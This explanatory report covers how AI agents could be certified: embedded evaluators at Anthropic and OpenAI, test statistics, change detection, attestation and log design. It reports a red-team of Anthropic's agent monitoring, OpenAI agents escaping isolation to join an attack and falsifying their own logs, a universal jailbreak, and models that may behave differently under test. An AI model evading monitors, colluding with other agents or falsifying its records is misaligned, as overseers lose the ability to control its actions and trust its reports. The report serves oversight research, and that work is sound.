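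Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start. The table gives the main options and what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Alignment here means that a model pursues the goals its developer intended, and redaction means removing confidential material from a report before publication.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
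| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's internal agents; limits on what those agents can do and reach; the alignment of its models | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable employees; the developer gives a specific reason for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
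| When does the work take place? | At the developer's discretion, on a schedule, after particular events or unannounced | Continuous work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance; the evaluator controls the text of its reports |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow rights of redaction for the developer |
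| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or another oversight body, or a government | A named senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body |

One argument for a continuous presence is timing. A company that can choose when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good result. A regular schedule removes that choice but gives staff time to tidy up. Unannounced visits would solve this, but it is difficult for the company to vet visitors, prepare their equipment and find people to supervise them at short notice.

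Evaluators on a permanent team may become reluctant to criticise the company's staff after sharing an office with them for a year. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators, or asking their colleagues outside the company to review the findings. However, rotation requires newcomers to learn complicated systems from the beginning, and few organisations have enough qualified people to rotate them often.

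Publication involves a similar compromise. An exit clause would let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing its findings, leaving only a statement that the assessment took place. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company hide a bad result. Charnock and colleagues discuss this option, but they ultimately want guarantees that developers can't block publication.

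They are more cautious about involving governments. They would like evaluators to take the most serious concerns to a public authority if the company's board fails to act, but they suggest adding this later because companies might otherwise refuse to participate. At first, evaluators could formally escalate a concern only as far as the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also want the agreement to preserve evaluators' whistleblower rights.

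### Three weeks at Anthropic

Charnock and colleagues describe an exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. According to METR (2026), its staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its agents. He wanted to know whether a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, could get past them. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the systems and internal information, and its staff answered his questions.

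Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. The company soon fixed some of them, one within a day. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on its model Opus 4.6. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by highly misaligned models, probably within days or weeks, but he thought the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower.

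He also tested whether Anthropic's agents could have exploited such weaknesses. He took 32 ideas for evading the company's controls, half of which a human had judged good and half bad, and asked the agents to tell which were which. The best agent scored 59 percent, little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A researcher who works on monitoring scored about 90 percent on 12 of the questions.

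Rein wrote that much of his confidence in Anthropic's monitoring depended on the agents' ignorance of the system. He expected that misaligned agents with full knowledge of it could get away with critical attacks. A more capable or better-informed model could therefore make his reassuring findings out of date, even if Anthropic changed nothing else.

Testing a private copy could not have produced these results, because the weaknesses were in Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues stress how hard some were to see without knowing that infrastructure, but Rein himself thought many were easy to guess and many others "highly non-obvious". Even a correct guess would have been hard to confirm from outside the company.

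The exercise was small, with one person examining part of the system for three weeks. The published account doesn't cover whether Anthropic's staff review alerts quickly enough to prevent harm, or describe any procedure for when the company refuses to fix a problem. Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. METR published the detailed findings in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which used them with other evidence to assess whether companies' internal agents could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

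### Six days at OpenAI

The second engagement followed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions that the researchers and OpenAI agreed on. The questions were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

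OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent logs with the original chain of thought, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. The evaluators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material. The evaluators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so they had to ask for data.

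The researchers' requests got them considerably more access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 logs, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers' draft reports pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and for the last visit it added 1,196 logs from a broader search. On that visit, the researchers also discovered that a term used throughout the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name.

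The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7 percent of the logs, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments, but they are a reason for caution when certifying an agent from its logs.

The agreed scope left out much of what supporters of inside access most want to know. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, or examine how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running all the models involved, reading complete logs, interviewing staff and searching the training data, among other things. OpenAI provided the interviews and most of the logs.

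Many logs were also extremely long, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the reading, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. These AI agents made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and METR expects that others remain. METR estimates that the logs captured a little over 90 percent of agent activity on the message board.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the engagement. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that the researchers worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement while they drafted and edited the report, though they stand by their substantive claims. A certifier that needed a company's goodwill for its next visit would face the same pressure when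 deciding whether to pass or fail an agent.

In another engagement, which METR lists under October 2026, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned agents. They also found several new weaknesses. Outsiders have now found previously unknown problems in both of the monitoring systems they examined this way, which is good evidence that inside access is useful, although the companies' own staff might soon have found the same problems.

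### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to the practice. He offered an outside team ongoing access, with desks at Anthropic, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

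Amodei's pledge goes further than the earlier engagements because a permanent team could follow up its findings and check whether a repair had worked. He also proposed narrower redaction rights than OpenAI had in August. Anthropic could remove material that was legally privileged, sensitive for security or commercial reasons, or confidential to third parties, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

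These were public promises, and their value depends on the contracts that follow. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a lot if the company alone decides what it means.

### Costs, secrets and the buyer's question

Embedding evaluators in a company is expensive, and qualified people are the scarcest resource. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from pre-release testing to do this work. Answering seven questions about one incident at OpenAI took three specialists six days on site and $400,000 of computing. Certifying hundreds of commercial agents this way would be impractical. Standard contracts and a company employee assigned to help the evaluators would reduce the cost, but the shortage of specialists would remain.

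Evaluators who work on site also learn things the company never meant to show them. They may overhear conversations or pick up how engineers solve problems, and this knowledge is harder to contain than a document. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate workspaces and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that an evaluator under strict enough rules could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

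Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company might fear that an evaluator's notes would end up in court too. As long as inviting evaluators is voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them.

The arrangement also suits a few large laboratories better than the many firms that build agents on other companies' models. If a small company sells an AI travel agent built on an OpenAI model, evaluators could visit its office and inspect its scaffold and customer complaints. But to examine how the model was trained, they would also need an invitation from OpenAI, which a small customer has little power to obtain.

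The most important objection to embedded assessments is that they mainly cover a company's practices, while a buyer wants to know how one product behaves. A developer with excellent monitoring could still sell an AI travel agent that confuses departure and arrival dates. Charnock and colleagues list testing unreleased models as a possible further use of embedded work, but the engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI did not involve testing a product for sale.

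### Which claims need inside access

Evaluators can settle some claims by testing a private copy of the agent, without visiting the company. They can check whether the travel agent asks for approval before it pays by counting how often it fails to ask over a few hundred bookings. They can also check whether it resists a specified set of attacks, such as hidden instructions on a hotel page, by building the pages and watching what the agent does.

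Other claims depend on the company's staff and systems. A developer might promise to detect unauthorised payments within a day. A private copy may not be connected to the system that will monitor customers' agents, and it doesn't include the people who read the alerts. An evaluator would need to stage a harmless incident in the live system and see how long the staff took to respond. The developer might also claim to have disclosed every serious failure it knows about. To check this, an evaluator would need to read its incident records and talk to the staff who used the agent, and even then would be more likely to find an omission than to prove that there were none.

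Rare failures don't fit neatly into either kind of claim. If the agent pays without approval once in 5,000 bookings, a test of 300 bookings would miss the fault about 94 percent of the time. But if the developer's staff had already made 50,000 trial bookings, the logs would probably contain about ten examples. The evaluator could ask for those logs as part of the developer's autonomy case, without working inside the company.

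An evaluator who only receives records from the company would depend on it to choose the right ones, as the researchers at OpenAI did when they received their first 285 logs. A short visit to compare the records with the company's own systems would reduce that dependence and cost much less than a permanent team.

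## The case for continued checks after release

The developer's records stop on the day the agent goes on sale, but customers may rely on the certificate for years. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that regulators assess compliance at the start and then assume that the company will keep serving the same model. Supporters of continued checks give three reasons why an early pass isn't enough. An evaluator can run far fewer tests than customers will make bookings. The agent and the services it uses keep changing. And outsiders may be unable to tell whether the agent on sale is the one that passed.

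### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an AI travel agent makes 100 test bookings and asks for approval before every payment. This is encouraging, but an agent that fails to ask once in 200 bookings on average would still pass the same test about 61 percent of the time.

The evaluator can calculate how high the failure rate might still be. If the agent fails in a fraction p of runs, and one run doesn't affect another, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

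p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on an agent's failure rate is close to 3/n, provided n is more than a few dozen. An agent with a failure rate above the limit would have produced a clean test less than 5 percent of the time. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100,000 customer bookings |
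|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 2,950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 990 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 300 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% (1 in 1,000) | 100 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 10 |

Strict claims therefore need a lot of testing. Supporting a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 250 hours if a person plays the customer for five minutes in each run. An evaluator who planned to tolerate one failure would need about 4,740 runs to support the same limit.

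The formula assumes that the runs are independent. An evaluator who repeats ten tasks ten times each has 100 runs, but if the agent always handles a given task the same way, the evaluator has learned about only ten tasks. The upper limit is then 26 percent instead of 3 percent.

The test tasks must also come from the same mix as customers' requests. Suppose the agent fails on every hotel site that keeps the user's card on file, and one customer booking in 50 involves such a site. If the evaluator's tasks include none of these sites, the agent will pass whether it is tested 100 times or 10,000, even though it fails 2 percent of the time in use. Before release, nobody knows exactly what customers will ask for. Attackers make the problem worse, because they look for requests that make the agent fail and then repeat them. Test results would also be a poor guide to behaviour in use if the model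 recognised a test and behaved differently.

Customers' bookings are by definition the right mix of cases, and a popular product soon has plenty of them. If a confirmation came before every payment in 30,000 logged bookings, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. This is a good argument for later checks when software can recognise a failure in the logs. But charges to a saved card bypass the payment tool, so comparing confirmations with logged payments would miss them. The evaluator would need card statements or customers' complaints to find them.

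### Trying until the agent passes

Feng and colleagues set no limit on how many times a developer can resubmit an agent that has failed its tests. Developers need to be able to resubmit an agent after fixing it, but repeated attempts also give a bad agent more chances to pass by luck.

Suppose an evaluator requires 100 runs without a failure, and the agent fails in 2 percent of runs. The agent passes with probability 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. If the developer submits the same agent five times and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.133)^5, or about 51 percent. With ten attempts, the chance is about 76 percent.

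This can happen without dishonesty if the developer makes a small change after each failure and believes the change has fixed the problem. A less scrupulous developer could take the same agent to five evaluators, none of whom knows about the others.

One remedy is to count every attempt. An evaluator that plans for up to five attempts would need to require 154 clean runs in each, instead of 100, to keep the overall risk at 5 percent for an agent at the 2.95 percent limit. Publishing the number of attempts would also let buyers distinguish an agent that passed on its first try from one that passed on its ninth. Both measures require evaluators to share a register of attempts, since each would otherwise count only its own tests.

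The evaluator should also use new tasks for each test. A developer that knows which hotel site caused a failure can add a rule for that site and leave the agent just as likely to fail on others. The developer still needs enough information to fix the fault, so the evaluator could describe the type of failure but keep the specific tasks private. It could also ask what the developer changed, and refuse to retest the agent if the change is unrelated to the fault.

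### Which changes should end a certificate

An agent usually changes after it is evaluated. Its developer may replace the model, rewrite the prompts, add tools or widen permissions. The company hosting the model may change its hardware or software, adjust the model to block a new attack, or switch to a lighter model when traffic is heavy. In 2025, modified system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) reached users of X's chatbot Grok in three separate incidents. According to Chauvin and colleagues, two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

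They also tried to measure how often models change without notice. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the same short request to 189 endpoints, the internet addresses at which companies serve particular models. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Of these, 34 involved models whose weights are public, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they watched. They couldn't confirm the changes. Two hosting companies said they could not share details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

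The agent's surroundings can also change without any action by its developer. A hotel site may start saving customers' cards, or replace its booking form with an AI agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis prepared for the Australian government, warns that failures can arise between agents in ways that no single organisation can control. A travel agent and a hotel's agent might each pass their own tests and still misunderstand each other about whether a reservation is final.

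Feng and colleagues would have the developer renew the certificate after such changes. They give the example of an agent that moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, where its user may start to give it different tasks. They allow a faster route for minor updates but don't explain how to tell which updates are minor. The developer will know about most changes first and has an interest in calling them minor.

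A better test is whether the change affects an argument, a piece of evidence or the scope of the autonomy case. The table applies this test to the invented case for a level 4 travel agent. In that case, a button controls payments, and training makes the model ask before it cancels a booking or sends passport details.

| Change | Effect on the autonomy case | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The payment button still works, but the evidence about cancellations and passports came from the old model | Repeat the tests for both, and check payments briefly |
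| A tool that edits existing bookings | The agent has a new way to cancel a trip | Suspend the certificate until the evaluator has tested the tool |
| A higher spending limit | The agent may behave as before, but each mistake costs more | Require a lower failure rate, and therefore more runs |
| An additional travel site | The site lies outside the certified scope | Keep the certificate for the old sites and test the new one |
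| Different wording on the confirmation screen | Users may misunderstand what they are approving | Try the new screen with users |
| Faster hosting software | Probably none | Compare a sample of results with earlier ones |
| A listed site starts saving cards | The site can charge the user without the button | Exclude the site until the developer fixes the problem |

Under Tuan and Sanyal's stricter rule, any new version voids the certificate, so a computer can apply the rule without anyone judging whether a change is minor. They also want certificates to expire, which would make the evaluator reassess the agent even when only the outside world has changed.

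The strict rule penalises repairs. If ChatGPT Agent had held such a certificate, OpenAI would have ended it by quickly repairing the flaws that CAISI found, even though the repairs made the agent safer. Another developer might have delayed the repairs to keep its certificate. A certification scheme could let developers release urgent security fixes at once, provided that they reported the fixes and the evaluator tested them soon afterwards.

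Frequent retesting can also be unfair to good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 9.5 percent chance of failing at least once in a 100-run test. If it must pass such a test every month without a failure, it has about a 70 percent chance of losing its certificate within a year. Combining the monthly results would be fairer when the agent hasn't changed much, since one failure in 1,200 runs is a good record.

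### Matching the released agent to the tested one

Renewal rules help only if customers receive the agent that passed. A company might put a cheaper model into the released product or deploy the wrong version by mistake.

The easiest safeguard is a version identifier, such as a model name with a date. It helps honest companies keep track of their products, but a company can change the system without changing the identifier. The documents linked to an identifier can also fall out of date. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observed in *IDs for AI Systems* that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original safety documentation.

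A cryptographic hash is harder to misuse. It is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one character in the file produces a different string. During the private test, the evaluator could record hashes of the model's weights, the scaffold, the prompts and the tool settings, and print them on the certificate. Anyone who later obtained the files could check that they matched. However, customers normally use an agent over the internet and never receive its files, so the developer could show them the right hash while running something else. A hash also doesn't show how large a change was, because correcting a spelling mistake alters it as completely as replacing the model does.

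#### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation connects the hash to the software that is running. The developer runs the agent in a protected area of a processor, which the rest of the machine can't alter. The hardware measures the software loaded there and signs the result with a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. A customer's software can check the signature and compare the measurement with the hash on the certificate.

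Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much this protection slows a small language model running on one Nvidia H100 chip. When the chip handled 64 requests at once, total output fell by less than 3 percent, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. The delay before the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by 15 percent. These slowdowns are modest, but a frontier model runs across many chips, and a test on one chip doesn't show how much the protection would slow it.

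Attestation requires the company's cooperation and trust in the chip's manufacturer. Outsiders must also know what the measured software does, and Cai and colleagues conclude that parts of it would have to be open source. As a partial alternative, an evaluator could privately examine and test the agent in the protected hardware, then publish only the measurement. Attestation would still cover only the software inside the protected area. If the travel agent sends payments through an outside service, attestation of the agent would not detect a change to that service.

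Researchers have also developed mathematical proofs that an answer came from a particular model, so users wouldn't need to trust a chipmaker. Chauvin and colleagues think these proofs require too much computation for now, since one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

#### Statistical tests for swapped models

If the company won't cooperate, an outsider can still compare the released model's answers with those of the genuine one. Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models usually named their family and developer but rarely gave their size correctly, and a hidden instruction could make them claim to be another company's model.

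The hardest substitute to detect was a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely so that it costs less to run. Software trained to tell the copy's writing from the original's was right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the two models' answers did better with large models, but it also did no better than chance when the copy supplied only a fifth of the answers. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software method could reliably detect a substitution by someone determined to hide it.

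Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible first tokens of its answer. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at the prices they used, compared with $146 for the statistical comparison of answers. On small models the method could detect a single step of further training, although it had trouble detecting a lighter form of training that makes much smaller changes. It can't distinguish a new model from new hosting equipment. It also requires an endpoint that returns the probabilities, and only 23 percent of those they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so.

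*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that restriction by using only the text of the answers. The method searches for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to give different answers, because a tiny change to the model can change which answer is more likely. It performed about as well as methods that use the probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. The useful prompts differ from model to model and may stop working once the model changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that uses the same fixed prompts for every model, so that an evaluator can keep comparing results after a change.

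The most recent test targets companies that resell access to other companies' models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly prompt a model to make a simple choice, such as picking a number or a colour. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices serves as a fingerprint. With five questions and 250 requests, costing less than five cents, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models.

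An evaluator could use the private test agent to record such a fingerprint before release, then compare it with the public product. However, Miao and colleagues set their test to raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time, so an evaluator who ran it every day would expect around 18 false alarms a year. Different settings can also trigger an alarm even when the model hasn't changed. The methods also test models rather than agents, and an AI travel agent might refuse to pick a colour because its instructions limit it to travel.

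A dishonest company might also recognise unusual test queries and send them to the genuine model while ordinary customers get the substitute, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Fixed prompts are especially easy to recognise.

The payment tool could have changed even if the models match perfectly. To check for this, the evaluator could buy the released product under an ordinary customer's name and repeat some of the behaviour tests with refundable bookings. This is slower and more expensive than asking for a colour, but it tests the whole agent, and the requests look like any other traveller's.

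### Certification during use

A certificate can also cover an agent while it is working. In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one conversation with one user. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as safety documents, certificates and past incidents.

In one example, a user is about to share sensitive information with another person's agent and worries that an attacker has hijacked it. A trusted third party reads the agent's interaction history and looks for prompt injections. If it finds none, it adds a certification to the agent's ID, and the user shares the information. A hotel could use the same procedure before accepting a booking from an AI travel agent.

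This check can detect that a particular copy of the agent read a malicious web page ten minutes ago, which no test before release could do. The result goes out of date quickly, because the agent may open another malicious page a minute later. A certifier would have to repeat the check before each important step or monitor the agent continuously.

The hotel also has to know that the ID is genuine. An attacker might alter it in transit, forge one in the certifier's name, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that encrypted connections, digital signatures and existing standards for labelling content could prevent these attacks. Because IDs also bring burdens and risks, they recommend limited trials, mainly where an agent makes large payments or contacts people.

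Later work on agent identity shows that much of this system is missing. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the identities of a model, an agent configured with particular prompts and tools, a running program, and the permission a person has delegated to it. A certificate from a private test applies to the configured agent, but the most mature technology identifies the running program. A hotel might therefore learn that the program comes from the right company without learning which prompts and tools it uses. If the travel agent passes part of the job to another agent, no standard in general use lets the hotel trace the permission back to the traveller.

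Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 22 percent of organisations give agents separate identities, while 46 percent run them on shared access keys. If several agents use the same key, a hotel can't tell which of them holds a certificate. Even reliable identification doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

### Incident reports

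Customers and website operators will discover some failures that neither the developer nor the evaluator has looked for. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find its incidents and repairs. If a malfunctioning agent floods several websites with requests, each operator could report the same ID to the company running the agent. The company would then see that the reports concerned one agent and could shut it down. Without a common ID, each operator could block the agent but couldn't warn the others.

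For certification, the evaluator would want to group incidents by version as well as by instance. Suppose the certificate sets a limit of one unapproved payment per 1,000 bookings, and customers report 35 in the first 20,000 bookings. The permitted rate would produce 20 on average, and 35 or more only about 0.15 percent of the time. This would be a good reason to suspend the certificate and investigate.

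Incident reports are much better evidence that a certificate was wrong than that it was right. A low number of reports can be misleading, because some customers won't notice an extra charge and others will ask their bank for a refund instead of reporting it. The evaluator also needs the total number of bookings to interpret the count, and usually only the developer knows that total.

### Harm, delay and privacy

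The main objection to relying on later checks is that monitoring after deployment "intervenes only after harm", as Tuan and Sanyal write. If an update makes the travel agent skip approval in 5 percent of bookings, and customers make 4,000 bookings a day, 200 bookings a day will involve an unapproved payment until someone stops it. A refund can reverse most of that damage, but nobody can take back a passport number that the agent has sent to a criminal.

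The objection has less force against checks that can stop an agent mid-task. Tuan and Sanyal also include a monitor that compares each event with the safety rules and can pause the agent, undo an action or call a person. A developer can also release an update gradually. If only 1 percent of customers received the faulty version, about two a day would face an unapproved payment. But evidence would also accumulate more slowly, and a fault that occurs once in 5,000 bookings might go unnoticed for months.

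Watching customers also intrudes on their privacy. An AI travel agent's history can reveal where people sleep, who travels with them and which hospital they are visiting. The scheme for certification during use would let the third party see the whole history. Removing names wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the times and details of an agent's activities can identify its user. If the company keeps a list connecting IDs to customer accounts, thieves could steal it or a government could demand it.

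Chan and colleagues suggest that a certifier could test the agent's behaviour while the agent is running, instead of reading its conversations. For payments, the developer could use its own systems to count the bookings made without a confirmation, and give the evaluator only the totals. The evaluator would learn nothing about individual customers but would have to trust the developer's count. It could check the count against a small sample of full records from customers who had agreed to share them, although those customers might not be typical.

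## What access and logs an evaluator needs

Before release, the travellers in a test are invented, so an evaluator can keep complete records of their bookings without invading anyone's privacy. But the evaluator can see only what the developer shares. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

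An evaluator can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next token, and some ability to fine-tune the model. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change everything inside the model, including its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input.

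Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each pairing one of these depths with an amount of information. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model much more capable than the last one. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. When they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

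### From models to agents

These levels are for testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The table adapts them to an evaluator who wants to certify an AI travel agent.

| What the evaluator receives | Level | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exactly as customers will get it | Not specified | Certifying a different product from the one on sale |
| System prompt, and a list of tools and permissions | AL1 | Overlooking a tool that can spend money or cancel a trip |
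| A version with safeguards off | AL1 | Mistaking a refusal for an inability |
| Chain of thought | AL1 | Misjudging why the agent did something |
| Settings used when the model runs | AL2 | Testing under different conditions from customers' |
| Responses of the safety filters | AL2 | Crediting the model with an attack that a filter stopped |
| Token probabilities and fine-tuning | AL2 | Missing rare actions, or abilities that a little training would bring out |
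| Detailed design of the scaffold | AL3 | Missing a route around a control, such as a payment that bypasses the payment tool |
| Activations and other internals | AL3 | Missing hidden behaviour that the test inputs don't trigger |

Charnock and colleagues place the scaffold's detailed design surprisingly late in this list, at AL3, because it can contain trade secrets and information useful to attackers. That makes sense for a capability test, where the evaluator can build its own scaffold. But the developer's scaffold is a large part of the travel agent and includes the confirmation screen and payment tool. An evaluator of agents would want to read at least the code for those controls, even without access to the model's internals. The levels allow this, since a company may give more access in one area than in another.

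A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why evaluators need a version with safeguards off. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, and OpenAI treats 80 percent, the score experts got, as a warning threshold. Astra scored 63 percent, but it refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. The model's real ability lies somewhere between those scores, so it could be above or below the threshold. A version that answered every question would give a much clearer result.

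Access to token probabilities can save an evaluator many test runs. Suppose the travel agent reaches a checkout page, and the model's next token determines whether it asks the user or pays. If the model gives paying a probability of 0.3 percent, the evaluator can read that figure directly. An evaluator who saw only the outputs would need about 1,000 runs to see it pay about three times. Token probabilities save less testing when a model reasons at length before acting, because its earlier reasoning may have already determined the choice. The evaluator would then have to have the model repeat its reasoning many times and average the probabilities.

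An evaluator can easily lose access to the release configuration at the last moment. Britain's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said its own testing confirmed a fix in the final configuration, but AISI could not verify it. A certifier in that position could certify only the earlier configuration, which nobody would be using.

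### Time to test

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues set the same minimum for AL1 and AL2, and expect AL3 to take longer. They argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can try existing tests and find the more obvious faults, but usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolds or repeat tests that went wrong.

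Evaluators have often had much less time. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, at most a quarter of the period in the Code. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists later examples from company documents. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, and its American counterpart had a week. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days that April. miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked it. The list may not be representative, because many companies don't disclose testing times.

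Access was again brief in September 2026, when Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. The longest recent access period on miclchen's list is METR's three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025.

Short testing periods have limited what evaluators were willing to conclude. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. It tested Astra and saw little misbehaviour, but didn't consider this substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the testing period was so short. A certifier may face more pressure to give a verdict, since a developer with a launch date set will want a pass or a fail.

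Much of the time goes to human work, which an evaluator can't speed up by running more copies of the agent. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each log, 300 logs take 50 hours, more than a working week. Deeper access can save some time, as token probabilities do, but extra documents help little if the evaluator has no time to read them.

The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may keep changing the agent during those four weeks. The evaluator could use the early weeks to build its tests and find faults in a preliminary version, then repeat the important tests on the final one. This works only if the developer stops making changes some days before launch.

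### What an agent log should contain

An agent's final message is a poor record of a run because it contains only what the agent reports having done and may leave out failed attempts. The table lists what a usable log would contain.

| Field | Example for the travel agent | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Identifiers for the model, scaffold and prompts; the spending limit | Whether the run used the configuration under test |
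| Instructions | The system prompt and the traveller's full request | Whether the agent broke a rule or never received it |
| Tool calls and their arguments | The number of the booking it tried to cancel | What the agent attempted, including actions that failed |
| Results | The full text of a hotel page, including hidden text | Whether the page misled the agent |
| Changes in the environment | The hotel's bookings and the card's charges before and after | Whether anything happened outside the logged tools |
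| Approval requests and replies | The exact wording, and whether a person or a program replied | Whether the approval was real and covered the action |
| Errors and retries | A payment that timed out, and the second attempt | Whether the agent paid twice or worked around a block |
| Timestamps | The time of every entry, from one clock | Whether approval came before the action |
| Reasoning, where shared | The original text or a summary, with any gaps marked | Why the agent may have acted as it did |

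Software outside the agent should write this log. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own actions, so a log that the agent can edit is weak evidence. The environment's records, such as card statements, provide another check because they show charges that bypass the payment tool.

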